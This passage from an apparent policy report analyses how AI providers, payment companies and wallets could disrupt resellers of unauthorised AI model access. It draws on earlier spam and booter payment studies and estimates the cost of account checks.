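Closing the payment account does more damage each time, but closing the pool does more damage per dollar spent. Automatic detection of pools would increase that advantage, because a provider could repeat the closure every day at little extra cost.

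These results depend mostly on how long the interruption lasts. If the relay had a spare wallet account ready and switched within an hour, closing the first one would do only about $220 of harm, far less than the investigator spent. If the wallet company instead barred the operator for 30 days, the harm would be $15,200, or almost $14 per dollar spent, and payments would be the much better target.

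The calculation may also overstate the revenue lost when payments stop. Someone who can't pay for pills may buy them elsewhere, but a relay customer with credit left can keep using the service and top up a week later, so the sale is only delayed. An empty account pool, however, interrupts the service immediately, even for customers who have already paid.

Lost revenue overstates the harm to a relay, because a relay that stops serving customers also stops using up accounts. If its profit margin is thin, it loses much less than the value of its missing sales. Lost profit would be a more accurate measure, but calculating it requires knowing what the relay pays for its supply.

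### How the trade differs from spam

The spam researchers had little reason to target the goods themselves, because their orders came from 13 suppliers, mostly in India, China and the United States, and they assumed there were many more. A relay selling genuine Claude, however, can get its answers only from Anthropic's model, and Anthropic can refuse to provide them if it can recognise the account.

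That refusal has to cover several routes. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Chinese companies reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. A relay can also switch to another provider's model if its customers will accept one, so controlling access to Claude doesn't control the whole market.

Payments to Chinese relays are harder to block than payments to spammers were. Levchenko and colleagues could recommend action in the West because Western customers were paying with Western cards. For the relays, American companies supply the goods but Chinese companies handle much of the money, so American banks never see many of the payments and can't refuse them. The wallet companies may not be eager to help, either. According to the reports Chang describes, Ant Group, which runs Alipay, is one of the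 companies that worked around Anthropic's restrictions.

Sellers can also avoid the banks by taking cryptocurrency. Thomas and colleagues note that card companies can close accounts on legal grounds, but that Bitcoin has no central company a defender could ask to do the same. A defender can act only where sellers exchange Bitcoin for ordinary money, and exchanges differ in how closely they check their customers.

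Payment also plays a different part in the relay business than it did for pill shops, because some relay customers are partly buying an easy way to pay. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found that ten of the 20 relays it examined advertised prices equal to or above the official ones. The sample wasn't random, so the true proportion could be very different, but those ten can't be attracting customers with discounts. If they could no longer take local payments, customers who can't use a foreign card would have much less reason to choose them. Pressure on wallets would therefore hurt these relays more than the cheap ones, whose customers might put up with an awkward payment method to save 90%.

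The best target also depends on who is acting. Accounts are the natural place for a provider to start, because it can keep closing them without anyone's permission. A bank or card company would do better to look for the relays that take cards, where the spam precedent applies most directly. Police and outside researchers may gain most by finding out whether a few wholesalers supply most of the account pools, because such wholesalers could be as valuable a target as the three banks were.

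## Cutting off sellers' payments

Levchenko and colleagues traced nearly all spam-advertised goods to three banks and predicted that pressure on banks would hurt the sellers. Within a year, brand owners were getting sellers' card accounts closed, and some of the same researchers studied the effects. A later campaign, with PayPal's help, targeted people who sold attacks on websites. Both campaigns did real damage, but much of it depended on features of cards and PayPal that most sellers of AI access can avoid.

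### The five parties to a card payment

When a customer types a card number into a merchant's website, the merchant sends it to its bank, called the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank asks the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card, to approve the payment. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the request between them. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and usually transfers it about a day later.

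The customer sees only a short description on a statement, but the issuing bank also receives the two numbers that test purchases rely on, one identifying the acquiring bank and the other identifying the merchant's account there.

Acquiring banks have good reason to be careful. A customer can dispute a charge months later, and if the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain that payment companies willing to take high-risk businesses such as online pharmacies may charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly withhold 10% of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. At any time, the amount withheld is:

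withheld money = share withheld × daily revenue × days

A pharmacy that took $50,000 a day would have 10% of 180 days' sales, or $900,000, held at the bank. If the bank closed the account over illegal sales, the pharmacy could lose all of that money and then spend weeks arranging a replacement account.

### From test purchase to closed account

The procedure has five steps:

1. The investigator places an order with a card whose issuing bank has agreed to share its records.
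2. Those records identify the acquiring bank and the merchant's account.
3. The owner of the brand sends the evidence to the card network, which tells the acquiring bank to deal with the merchant or face a fine.
4. The acquiring bank closes the account and may keep the withheld money.
5. The investigator orders again to see whether the seller has found a new account.

A test purchase typically costs a few tens of dollars. Two changes in 2011 gave complaints more force. In June, Visa named counterfeit goods and unlawful drug sales in its rules and raised its fines. In September, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group, announced a shared website where brand owners could report sellers.

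The third step depends on who complains, because only a brand's owner can say with authority that a shop has no right to sell its products. Two sellers of counterfeit software took advantage of this by dropping the complaining company's products. They kept their bank accounts and went on selling other companies' software.

### What closing card accounts did

McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 orders over about two years, and 429 succeeded. The orders went to 40 affiliate programmes, of which 25 sold drugs and 15 sold counterfeit software. Thirty acquiring banks processed the orders. Five of those banks handled only one or two orders each, which suggests that the programmes tried them briefly and failed to keep their accounts.

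The researchers also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints by brand owners, most made from November 2011 onwards. In all but a handful of cases, the account stopped appearing in their orders within 30 days of a complaint. PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, lost accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia and opened new ones at the same two banks. After another round of complaints, it lost those too and moved to two banks in China.

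To see how losing an account affected the seller, the researchers looked at the next order they placed with the same programme. They compared 48 accounts that had drawn a complaint with 185 that had stopped working for some other reason.

| Next order from the same programme | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank, account seen before | 3 (6%) | 20 (11%) |
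| Same bank, new account | 2 (4%) | 47 (25%) |
| Different bank, account seen before | 13 (27%) | 20 (11%) |
| Different bank, new account | 20 (42%) | 64 (35%) |
| No further successful order | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

Complaints made sellers much more likely to have to change banks, which happened after 69% of complaints and 45% of other closures. But orders stopped succeeding almost as often without a complaint as with one, so a complaint usually led to an expensive move rather than the end of the business.

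The results are more encouraging for software than for pharmacies. Six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints were followed by no further successful orders, compared with eight of the 44 that didn't. For pharmacies, the share was slightly lower among accounts that drew complaints (four of 32) than among those that didn't (26 of 141). The numbers are small, so chance could explain either difference. Brand owners also chose their targets, and a failed order sometimes meant only that the seller had spotted the investigator.

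The better evidence that the counterfeit software trade collapsed comes from the sellers. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. One forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software), and a week later someone posted that all the programmes had closed. This was an exaggeration, because the researchers could still buy from a few.

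A single software manufacturer ran this campaign, complaining about every programme and following each one to its next account. McCoy and colleagues think this persistence was decisive, because even a bank that specialised in risky merchants wouldn't want a customer who was certain to bring more complaints. The complaints may not have been the only cause, though, because a Latvian bank that served some of the programmes got into serious trouble in the same month for unrelated reasons.

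Pharmacies were less affected. They were a larger and more profitable business, and brand owners targeted them less thoroughly. Several programmes closed or lost sales, but most found new banks.

### How sellers fought back

Some sellers disguised their payments. Each card payment carries a code for the merchant's type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy orders had the correct code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, false codes such as those for cosmetics or groceries became common, appearing on nearly 70% of pharmacy orders in the last two months of the study. One software programme ran its sales through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. These arrangements were fragile because a false code is itself a serious breach, so a bank could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

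Others tried to keep investigators out. If a seller refuses an order before contacting the bank, investigators learn nothing about the account. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned to confirm orders, and some asked for a photo ID or a prescription. Screening also drove away genuine customers. After one programme began asking new customers for ID, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. A few programmes accepted only existing customers, although repeat orders had made up 30% of sales at pharmacies the researchers studied earlier.

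Screening later became a service that merchants could buy. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes payment companies that handle card sales for counterfeiters and share lists of suspected test buyers with each other. An investigator who reuses a name, card issuer or network address may therefore be rejected even by shops they have not tried before. McCoy had told Krebs on Security (2013) that shops would turn away some real customers to avoid a test purchase, because a single test purchase could lead to a large fine. The payment companies also set up shell companies to open bank accounts, McCoy said in an interview for *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks* (Jacob, 2018).

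*Priceless* tracked merchant accounts, but not the number of spam emails or the sellers' total revenue, so this evidence doesn't show that pressure on banks reduced spam. When a programme closes, it stops paying commission, typically 40% of a drug sale, and spammers lose their reason to advertise it, but they can still advertise something else.

### PayPal and the attack sellers

Booters are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions typically cost $10 to $300 a month. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) monitored the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks from April 2014, then began reporting them to PayPal. Tracing PayPal accounts was cheaper than tracing cards, because the researchers could use software to find a booter's account without buying a subscription.

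PayPal froze the accounts it judged abusive and any money in them. The average life of an account fell from almost eight days to about three. The share of time that PayPal payments were unavailable rose from 20% before the campaign to 63%. Seven of the 23 booters closed during the study, and at least one defunct service blamed its losses on PayPal. The study had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway.

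One booter used 22 accounts after the campaign began, twice as many as before, and had no long interruption. Others sent customers to PayPal through an intermediate website, which hid the booter's web address from PayPal. Some made customers open a support ticket to get the payment details, so that software could no longer collect them. Most booters also began accepting Bitcoin.

Bitcoin was a poor substitute for PayPal. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin and sold subscriptions to fewer than 2% of its registered users, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser was notorious, so many people probably registered out of curiosity, but 42 of its 225 support tickets came from people who wanted to pay by PayPal.

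The most detailed evidence comes from vDOS, a large booter whose database an intruder copied before police arrested the owners. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyses two years of its records, and Krebs on Security (2017) reports the results. By August 2015 monthly PayPal income had fallen $12,458 below its average for the previous five months, a drop of 44%. A $6,360 rise in Bitcoin income replaced about half of the loss. vDOS then tried other card processors, but these accounts rarely lasted, and they brought in $18,167 in September 2015 and only $1,700 the following June. Total revenue fell from a peak of more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000.

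The number of attacks also fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. This is the only result from either campaign that measures harm to victims and not just to sellers. But the attack records were incomplete, and some customers may have bought attacks elsewhere.

Revenue may also overstate how much the owners lost. An anonymous reader of the Krebs article claimed that owners usually kept less than half of their PayPal takings because PayPal froze their accounts. If so, $20,000 in Bitcoin, which nobody could freeze, might have been worth as much to them as $40,000 through PayPal. Nobody has confirmed the claim, but it is a good reason to look at what sellers can withdraw as well as what customers pay.

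### How relay customers pay

The audit *Real Money, Fake Models* recorded the payment methods of its 17 relays in late 2025. Sixteen took Alipay, WeChat Pay or both. Three took USDT, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value) issued by the company Tether. Readers can use these records to work out which relays would have no listed payment method left if one method became unavailable.

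| Payment method closed | Relays that used it | Relays with no other listed method |
|---|---|---|
| Alipay | 14 | 3 |
| WeChat Pay | 12 | 0 |
| Both wallets | 16 | 12 |
| USDT | 3 | 0 |
| PayPal | 1 | 0 |
| Cards | 1 | 0 |

Acting against both wallets could stop most of these relays from taking new money, at least briefly, but acting against only one would do little. Cards and PayPal hardly matter for these relays. The sample leans towards wallets because the relays were found through code by academics, most of whom worked in places such as China. Cryptocurrency was much more common among the services that Chainalysis surveyed.

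### Cards and PayPal

The booters are a useful precedent for dealing with small sellers who have customers outside China. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a marketplace that resold unauthorised access to more than 30 AI providers. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) considers it the first stolen-access operation with a clear commercial marketplace. PayPal could treat such a seller as it treated the booters, and it has strong grounds to do so because the access is stolen. However, the seller would keep the customers willing to pay in cryptocurrency.

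A small seller that lost PayPal would also struggle to get its own merchant account for card payments. Karami and colleagues put the upfront costs, fees and potential fines for a dedicated high-risk account at $25,000 to $50,000, more than most booters (DDoS-for-hire services) could afford.

Complaints against an ordinary relay would be harder to win. If the relay sells genuine Claude, Anthropic might have to argue that it is misusing Anthropic's trademark or breaking the payment company's rules. Evidence of model substitution could strengthen a complaint, because a relay that sells a small open-weight model under Claude's name looks much more like a counterfeiter.

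Relays could also copy the software sellers' trick. If only Anthropic complained, a relay could drop Claude and keep selling GPT and Gemini. Complaints from several providers would leave it with less to sell. Relays usually sell prepaid credit, so the payment record need not show any link to AI. An investigator who buys credit should therefore spend some of it and record what it bought.

### WeChat Pay and Alipay

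A wallet company can act more directly than Visa because it runs the seller's account itself, while Visa has to persuade an acquiring bank. Finding the account is also feasible, since the audit could determine whether each relay's money went to an individual or a company.

Personal wallets are a weaker target than merchant accounts because losing one costs a seller little. The hypothetical relay from the previous section takes in $1,000 a day. With a high-risk card account, it could have 0.1 × $1,000 × 180 = $18,000 withheld at the bank. With a wallet that the operator empties every evening, it risks at most one day's takings, or $1,000.

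Chinese payment accounts require a verified identity, so wallet companies could make closures more disruptive by barring the person as well as closing the account. The operator would then need an account in somebody else's name. A defender could measure the disruption by making a small payment to the relay each day after a closure and noting when a new recipient appears. Closures are only a nuisance if that takes an hour, but wallets may be an effective place to intervene if it takes a week and the new recipient soon disappears as well.

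These companies would be more likely to act on a complaint that a relay is an unregistered AI service than on one that it violates an American provider's terms of service, especially if the complaint came from a Chinese regulator. A regulator might be concerned about leaked data, which the Ministry of State Security has warned about. If wallets became unreliable, cryptocurrency would be an awkward replacement for relays, because China bans trading in it and most of their customers are used to paying by phone.

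### Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

Asking exchanges to refuse a seller's Bitcoin is likely to be the main option against malicious chatbot services such as WormGPT.

Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, can block an address so that the USDT there can't move. Circle can do the same with its stablecoin, USDC. An investigator can make a small purchase to learn the seller's address, follow the money on the public blockchain to the address where the seller collects it, and pass the evidence to the police or the issuer. Blocking the collection address does more damage than blocking the one shown to a single customer.

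A freeze locks only the balance at an address when the freeze takes effect. If the relay in the example took all its payments in USDT, a well-timed freeze could lock up to about $30,000 if it cashed out monthly, but at most about $1,000 if it cashed out daily. The relay could then create a new address for free. Sellers who fear a freeze can also switch to Bitcoin, though its price fluctuates and their customers may not own any.

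Issuers are more likely to act on a police request about theft or fraud than on an AI company's complaint that someone broke its terms. Freezes are therefore better suited to stopping the resale of stolen keys than to stopping relays that split legitimate subscriptions.

### Escrow markets on Telegram

Some Chinese-language markets on Telegram offer a "guarantee" service, holding the buyer's USDT until the seller delivers. The service suits large one-off deals better than small top-ups, so in the AI trade it would be most useful to a relay buying accounts in bulk. How much AI access is sold this way is unclear.

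An escrow operator handles money for many sellers, so freezing its funds could disrupt more sales than freezing any one seller's address, and could trap money from many unfinished deals. But sellers can replace an escrow operator too. After Telegram banned Haowang Guarantee, then the largest of these escrow markets, in May 2025, much of its business moved to rivals on the same app.

### Civitai's loss of card payments

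The closest AI precedent involves a lawful company, Civitai, which runs a website where people share image-generating models and buy credits to make pictures with them. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* recounts that reporters had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of others without their consent.

In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all adult content or lose its card payments, according to Civitai (2025). In May, Civitai banned some kinds of adult content and restricted images of real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that it made these changes to try to satisfy a processor. The processor still withdrew on 22 May, a day earlier than Civitai had told its customers. According to LA Weekly, the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit material.

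Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) promised that credit card payments would resume the following month. They did not resume until October, through Stripe, and then only on a separate site without adult content. Meanwhile, the main site turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying credits fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

That drop is close to the fall in vDOS's revenue, but it is a drop in buyers, not revenue. Civitai had urged customers to stock up on credits and take out annual memberships before the cut-off, so some may not have needed to buy more. The new content rules may have driven others away. Even so, the case suggests that losing card payments can deprive an AI service of a large share of its buyers without shutting it down.

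The Civitai case also shows payment companies changing what a service offers. Tensor.Art, a rival, banned adult content and images of real celebrities that July, saying that card organisations had imposed mandatory requirements (404 Media, 2025). A relay can't comply by dropping part of what it offers, because it has no right to resell any of that access. Losing card payments would also hurt most relays less than it hurt Civitai.

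### Getting payment companies to act

Card networks have weak incentives to remove bad merchants. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* explains that Visa and Mastercard earn about a tenth of a percent of each sale, while banks pay to refund cheated customers. Banks typically pass the networks' fines on to the merchant. The American company iWorks was fined about $5 million in a single year and kept trading. Banks had added it and its related companies 29 times to a Mastercard database of merchants that had lost their accounts. A Visa executive testified that Visa had not banned a merchant in at least 16 years, because online merchants could come back under a new name.

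This is consistent with *Priceless*, where accounts usually disappeared within a month of a complaint, because closing one account doesn't bar the merchant from the network. The counterfeit software programmes suffered because a brand owner found their new accounts and complained again. iWorks had cheated thousands of consumers, but none of them had the means to follow it from bank to bank. AI providers are better placed to do that, if they are willing to keep paying for test purchases.

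Publicity also helps persuade payment companies to act. Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments for Pornhub in December 2020, after a *New York Times* exposé about abuse videos on the site. Regulators can pressure payment processors too. In a 2026 statement, commissioners of the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, cited a processor that had settled charges over its work for a fraudulent business-coaching scheme.

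A payment company under pressure may drop lawful customers too. 404 Media points out that Stripe cut off WishTender, a wish-list site that sex workers use and that doesn't allow nudity, even though Stripe had been handling payments for Civitai. An advocate for adult performers told 404 Media that such bans push people towards payment systems that take a much larger share of their income.

AI resellers could face the same problem. A payment company that is told only that "AI resellers" are risky might close the accounts of authorised aggregators such as OpenRouter. Complaints should therefore identify a particular account and include the record of a test purchase and the provider's confirmation that the seller has no resale agreement. The payment company should also give the merchant a quick way to appeal, so that a lawful reseller can show its contract before it runs out of money.

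## Making accounts costly to obtain in bulk

A provider needs the cooperation of a bank or wallet company to cut off payments, but it can change its own sign-up rules at any time. Each requirement it adds raises an account merchant's costs. An honest customer only has to photograph a passport once, while a relay with 200 accounts in its pool may need 200 passports, and another each time the provider bans an account. Whether that hurts the relay depends on how much it earns from an account before losing it.

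### When an account pays for itself

Suppose that an account costs a relay c to obtain and earns it v a day, and that each day the provider has a chance h of banning it. The account earns v on its first day, earns v again on the second with probability 1 − h, and so on:

expected earnings = v + v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + … = v/h

The account is worth buying if v/h is more than c. With c = $40, v = $6 a day and h = 0.1, the account lasts ten days on average and earns $60, so the relay makes a $20 profit. If the provider doubles h to 0.2, the account earns $30 and the relay loses $10. The relay breaks even when h is 0.15.

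Sign-up checks raise c, and detection after sign-up raises h. A provider can also lower v by limiting how much a new account can use.

The formula overstates what a relay can earn from an account that runs on free credit, because the credit runs out. A relay that sells $60 worth of tokens a day at a tenth of the official price earns $6 a day, but it uses up a $100 credit in less than two days and earns $10 in total. If the account cost $40, the relay would lose money even if the provider never banned the account.

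This limit seems to matter, judging by current asking prices. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) describes a shop selling accounts with Amazon's cloud service for $30, $45 or $70. Resold at Poison Claude's prices, Amazon's new-customer credit of up to $200 would bring in $10 to $30. A relay that bought from this shop just for the credit would at best break even. Relays that rely on free credit therefore probably register accounts themselves or buy them wholesale for much less.

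### Email and phone checks

The best evidence on how much a check adds to the price of an account is more than ten years old. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, and those without one $30, although merchants could buy the email addresses for about $6 per thousand. Some of the difference may be because better merchants were more likely to confirm addresses.

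Twitter didn't require a phone number, but the same merchants advertised Facebook accounts at 10 cents without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. The researchers had no permission to buy Facebook accounts, so they couldn't check whether these offers were genuine.

A second study shows how quickly merchants can undo such a price increase. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined 300,000 that Google had disabled. Merchants charged 8.5 to 50 cents per account. During the study, the market price fell by 30 to 40%. Some merchants had combined free internet phone services so that solving one CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, gave them enough numbers for 25 accounts.

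Google's limits on internet phone numbers and certain carriers then brought the price back to its level before the trick, but no higher. When the researchers bought more accounts three months later, some merchants had already moved to internet phone services new to the team. Thomas and colleagues recommend watching the black-market price as an early warning, since a sudden fall may mean a defence has stopped working.

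An AI provider could use the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) to track what vendors charge each day to receive a sign-up code by text message. The index covers OpenAI, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. In the year to July 2025, a code for an average platform cost $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but only 26 cents with an American number and 10 cents with a British one. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules.

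Strict rules in one country do little to protect an AI provider, because a merchant can use phone numbers from the cheapest country the provider accepts. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling foreign ones.

Providers can also make the cheapest phone numbers less useful by recognising virtual numbers, which businesses can rent by the thousand. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%, and much of the difference came from platforms recognising virtual numbers. If a vendor charged 26 cents per attempt and gave no refunds, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of a verified account to $1.24. Merchants can get around this by using real SIM cards or other people's phones. Trend Micro's *SMS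 PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws* describes vendors that relied on phones infected with malware.

A provider could also check the phone number again by sending a second code before it allows heavy use. Merchants in the Google study typically had access to a number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for at least a month. A second check would force merchants to keep control of each number for longer, but it would also lock out some honest users who had changed their number.

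### Cards, free credits and passkeys

Nobody has published how much Anthropic's card and billing-address checks add to the price of a Claude account. DomainTools found Gmail accounts selling for about $1.40 and Amazon cloud accounts for $30 or more, but part of the gap reflects the credit and computing power that come with the cloud accounts. Account merchants have adapted to card checks by buying cards from specialists.

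Reducing free credit can do more than adding a cheap check. Anthropic's free credit is only $5, according to Qian. Resold at a tenth of the official price, it would bring in 50 cents, and an American phone code would cost 26 cents on average. The same code would cost less than 3% of the $10 earned from reselling a $100 credit. A provider can therefore offer a small credit at first and release the rest once the customer has passed a stronger check or paid a bill.

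Limits on sign-ups from one network address will stop careless abusers. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service from 251 addresses. But merchants in the Twitter study registered 79% of their accounts from unique addresses, and the best-equipped merchant had an estimated 22,000 addresses available on a single day.

Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential stored on a phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It argues that bots can't create passkeys cheaply in bulk, and reports that it hasn't yet seen one in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey products, and that absence is weak evidence because so few services require passkeys that fraudsters have had little reason to learn how to fake them. A passkey also doesn't prove that a customer is new, since one phone can store passkeys for many accounts.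 There are no figures on how much the requirement would add to an account's price.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

The checks above apply to whoever opens the account, so a Chinese company could pass all of them by using a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally prohibited this in September 2025. It bans firms that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions Anthropic doesn't serve, as well as firms controlled from those regions through other ownership structures. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company is therefore not allowed to use Claude, wherever its staff work.

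The rule probably adds nothing to the price of an ordinary account, because account merchants don't sign up as subsidiaries of large Chinese firms. It mainly affects companies that care about their contracts. A company determined to evade it can buy access through a reseller or an entity with different owners on paper. When Anthropic checks a business, it asks for the company's name, address and registration number, which identify the company but don't by themselves show who owns it.

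### Government ID and rented identities

The ID and selfie check that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 requires a physical ID. Scans, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs don't count, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona, carries out the check.

Anthropic checks ID for only some accounts, which limits how much the checks raise prices. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic described the ID requirement in its new privacy policy in June as a way for a small group of users with flagged accounts to appeal. If a merchant can buy a verified identity for $30 and Anthropic checks one account in ten, the average cost of an account rises by $3.

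OpenAI's rule for software developers is harder to get around. 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that since April 2025 an organisation has had to verify a physical ID to use OpenAI's advanced models through the API, and that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Suppose a relay has 200 verified organisations and loses a tenth of them each day. It would need 20 new ones a day, which over 90 days takes IDs from about 1,800 people, and finding that many people may be harder than paying them.

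The rule doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and a relay might need far fewer than 200 organisations if each one can handle a lot of traffic. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the rule completely shuts out people who hoard and resell accounts.

Suppliers have adapted to ID checks too. Qian reports that documents and faces forged with AI have passed the checks on major platforms. She also describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to complete the checks themselves, though it's unclear how common this is.

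The price of such an identity is also uncertain. Qian's closest comparison is Worldcoin, a project that gave people a digital identity in return for an iris scan. Dealers sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. Identities that only have to pass weaker checks may be much cheaper. DomainTools found a shop selling TikTok accounts for about $3.20 each, and its stock included accounts that had passed China's real-name registration.

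People who rent out their identities can suffer long afterwards. A buyer who has someone's face and documents can use them to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the police may then look for the person who rented them out. A provider that introduces ID checks should count this harm among their drawbacks, even though the victims aren't its customers.

### Vetting for the most capable models

Providers now apply their strictest checks to a small number of customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but in October the company set up three levels of access for security professionals who qualify (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three include its most capable models, with fewer blocks than the public gets.

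OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue and a Red level for approved users. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the released version to defensive work and is opening the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak. A specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in November and is open only to organisations with Red access and a further approval. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* adds that these organisations must use multi-factor login.

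The US government has occasionally vetted customers itself. In June it approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, under an arrangement that OpenAI called temporary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

This tiered system makes an ordinary account less useful to a criminal hacker, because the model behind it should refuse most of the hacker's requests. It also lets providers vet a few organisations thoroughly instead of asking every student for a passport. However, those organisations' accounts become more valuable to steal. Tiers also make little difference to relay customers who only want help with ordinary programming, and these customers seem to be most of the market.

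### Whether a higher price is enough

Qian argues that each new check has created a business that gets around it. Phone checks led to SIM farms, and ID checks led to recruiters who collect people's facial data. She compares this to China's Great Firewall, which created a thriving trade in VPNs, the tools people use to get past its blocks. The new suppliers also serve customers outside the AI market. A SIM farm used to fill account pools can also send phishing texts, so a stricter check at Anthropic could help criminals who have no interest in Claude.

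The usual reply is that a check only has to make accounts more expensive, even if people can still pass it. The price evidence partly supports this, since phone-verified accounts sold for more and Google's limits reversed the fall in price. But a higher price reduces the trade only if relays lose money or customers stop buying.

The break-even model roughly shows how large the increase would have to be. On average, a relay spends h × c a day replacing each account. In the first example that is $4, which leaves $2 of the $6 as profit. Suppose the relay wants to keep that $2, its customers buy as much as before, and it starts at the usual price of about 14% of the official rate.

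| Change | Account cost (c) | Daily ban chance (h) | Daily earnings needed | Price as share of official rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 0.1 | $6 | 14% |
| Every account needs a $30 identity | $70 | 0.1 | $9 | 21% |
| Bans become twice as likely | $40 | 0.2 | $10 | 23% |
| Both | $70 | 0.2 | $16 | 37% |

Even with an ID check for every account, this relay would still sell Claude at 79% off, and probably few customers would leave. Better detection alone would have about as little effect. The two work much better together, because each ban then destroys an account that was more expensive to obtain. A provider that spends everything on sign-up checks and rarely bans anyone wastes much of that money.

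Higher prices will also drive away the wrong people first, because students and hobbyists are likely to give up before a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars. Qian points out that a terrorist could use the same routes as a blocked programmer. Higher prices might not deter an AI developer copying Claude's answers either. At $30 each, identities for a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $600,000, which a well-funded company could afford.

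Costlier sign-ups may also push relays towards stolen accounts, whose owners have already passed the checks. If stolen accounts sell for less than newly verified ones cost, stricter checks shift the harm from the provider to its customers.

### What the checks cost honest users

Some honest people will fail identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, who lost a paid account immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported the same. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't ban Russian citizens. Refugees who have only temporary identity papers would also fail, because Anthropic doesn't accept those documents.

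Blocking sign-ups by phone carrier can also shut out many honest users. In the Google study, merchants used several Indian carriers heavily, yet about 98% of the accounts verified through those carriers were good. Blocking one of them would have turned away about 49 honest users for each abusive account. Google instead limited how many accounts each number could verify.

ID checks also create sensitive records. Anthropic's policy covers the document, the selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. Users have criticised Persona over how long it keeps data. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that neither company may use them for marketing, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. Users who verify their identity still have to trust that nobody will connect it to years of private conversations without good reason.

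Some people need to avoid that connection altogether. A journalist may want to ask a model about a leaked document, or someone planning to leave a violent partner may share a phone bill with that partner. Malaysiakini (2025) notes that people buy phone verifications to get around censorship and do research as well as to commit fraud. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of public phone numbers that anyone can use to receive codes, lists privacy among the reasons people use them. A provider can't tell these people from a relay operator by phone number.

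A provider can distinguish a person with a private question from a relay by how much they use, since the person needs only a few answers and the relay needs enough to resell. The provider could therefore let people use a small amount without ID and ask for more proof as their use grows.

By the break-even rule, that amount would have to be small. If an anonymous account costs a merchant 26 cents, the price of an American phone code, and the provider bans a tenth of resold accounts each day, pooling becomes unprofitable when an account earns less than 2.6 cents a day. At the usual relay price, 2.6 cents buys tokens that would cost about 19 cents at the official rate, enough for a few short conversations but not a day's work with a coding agent. The provider could offer more if it raised the cost of a phone number or caught resold accounts sooner.

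## Finding and closing resold accounts and stolen keys

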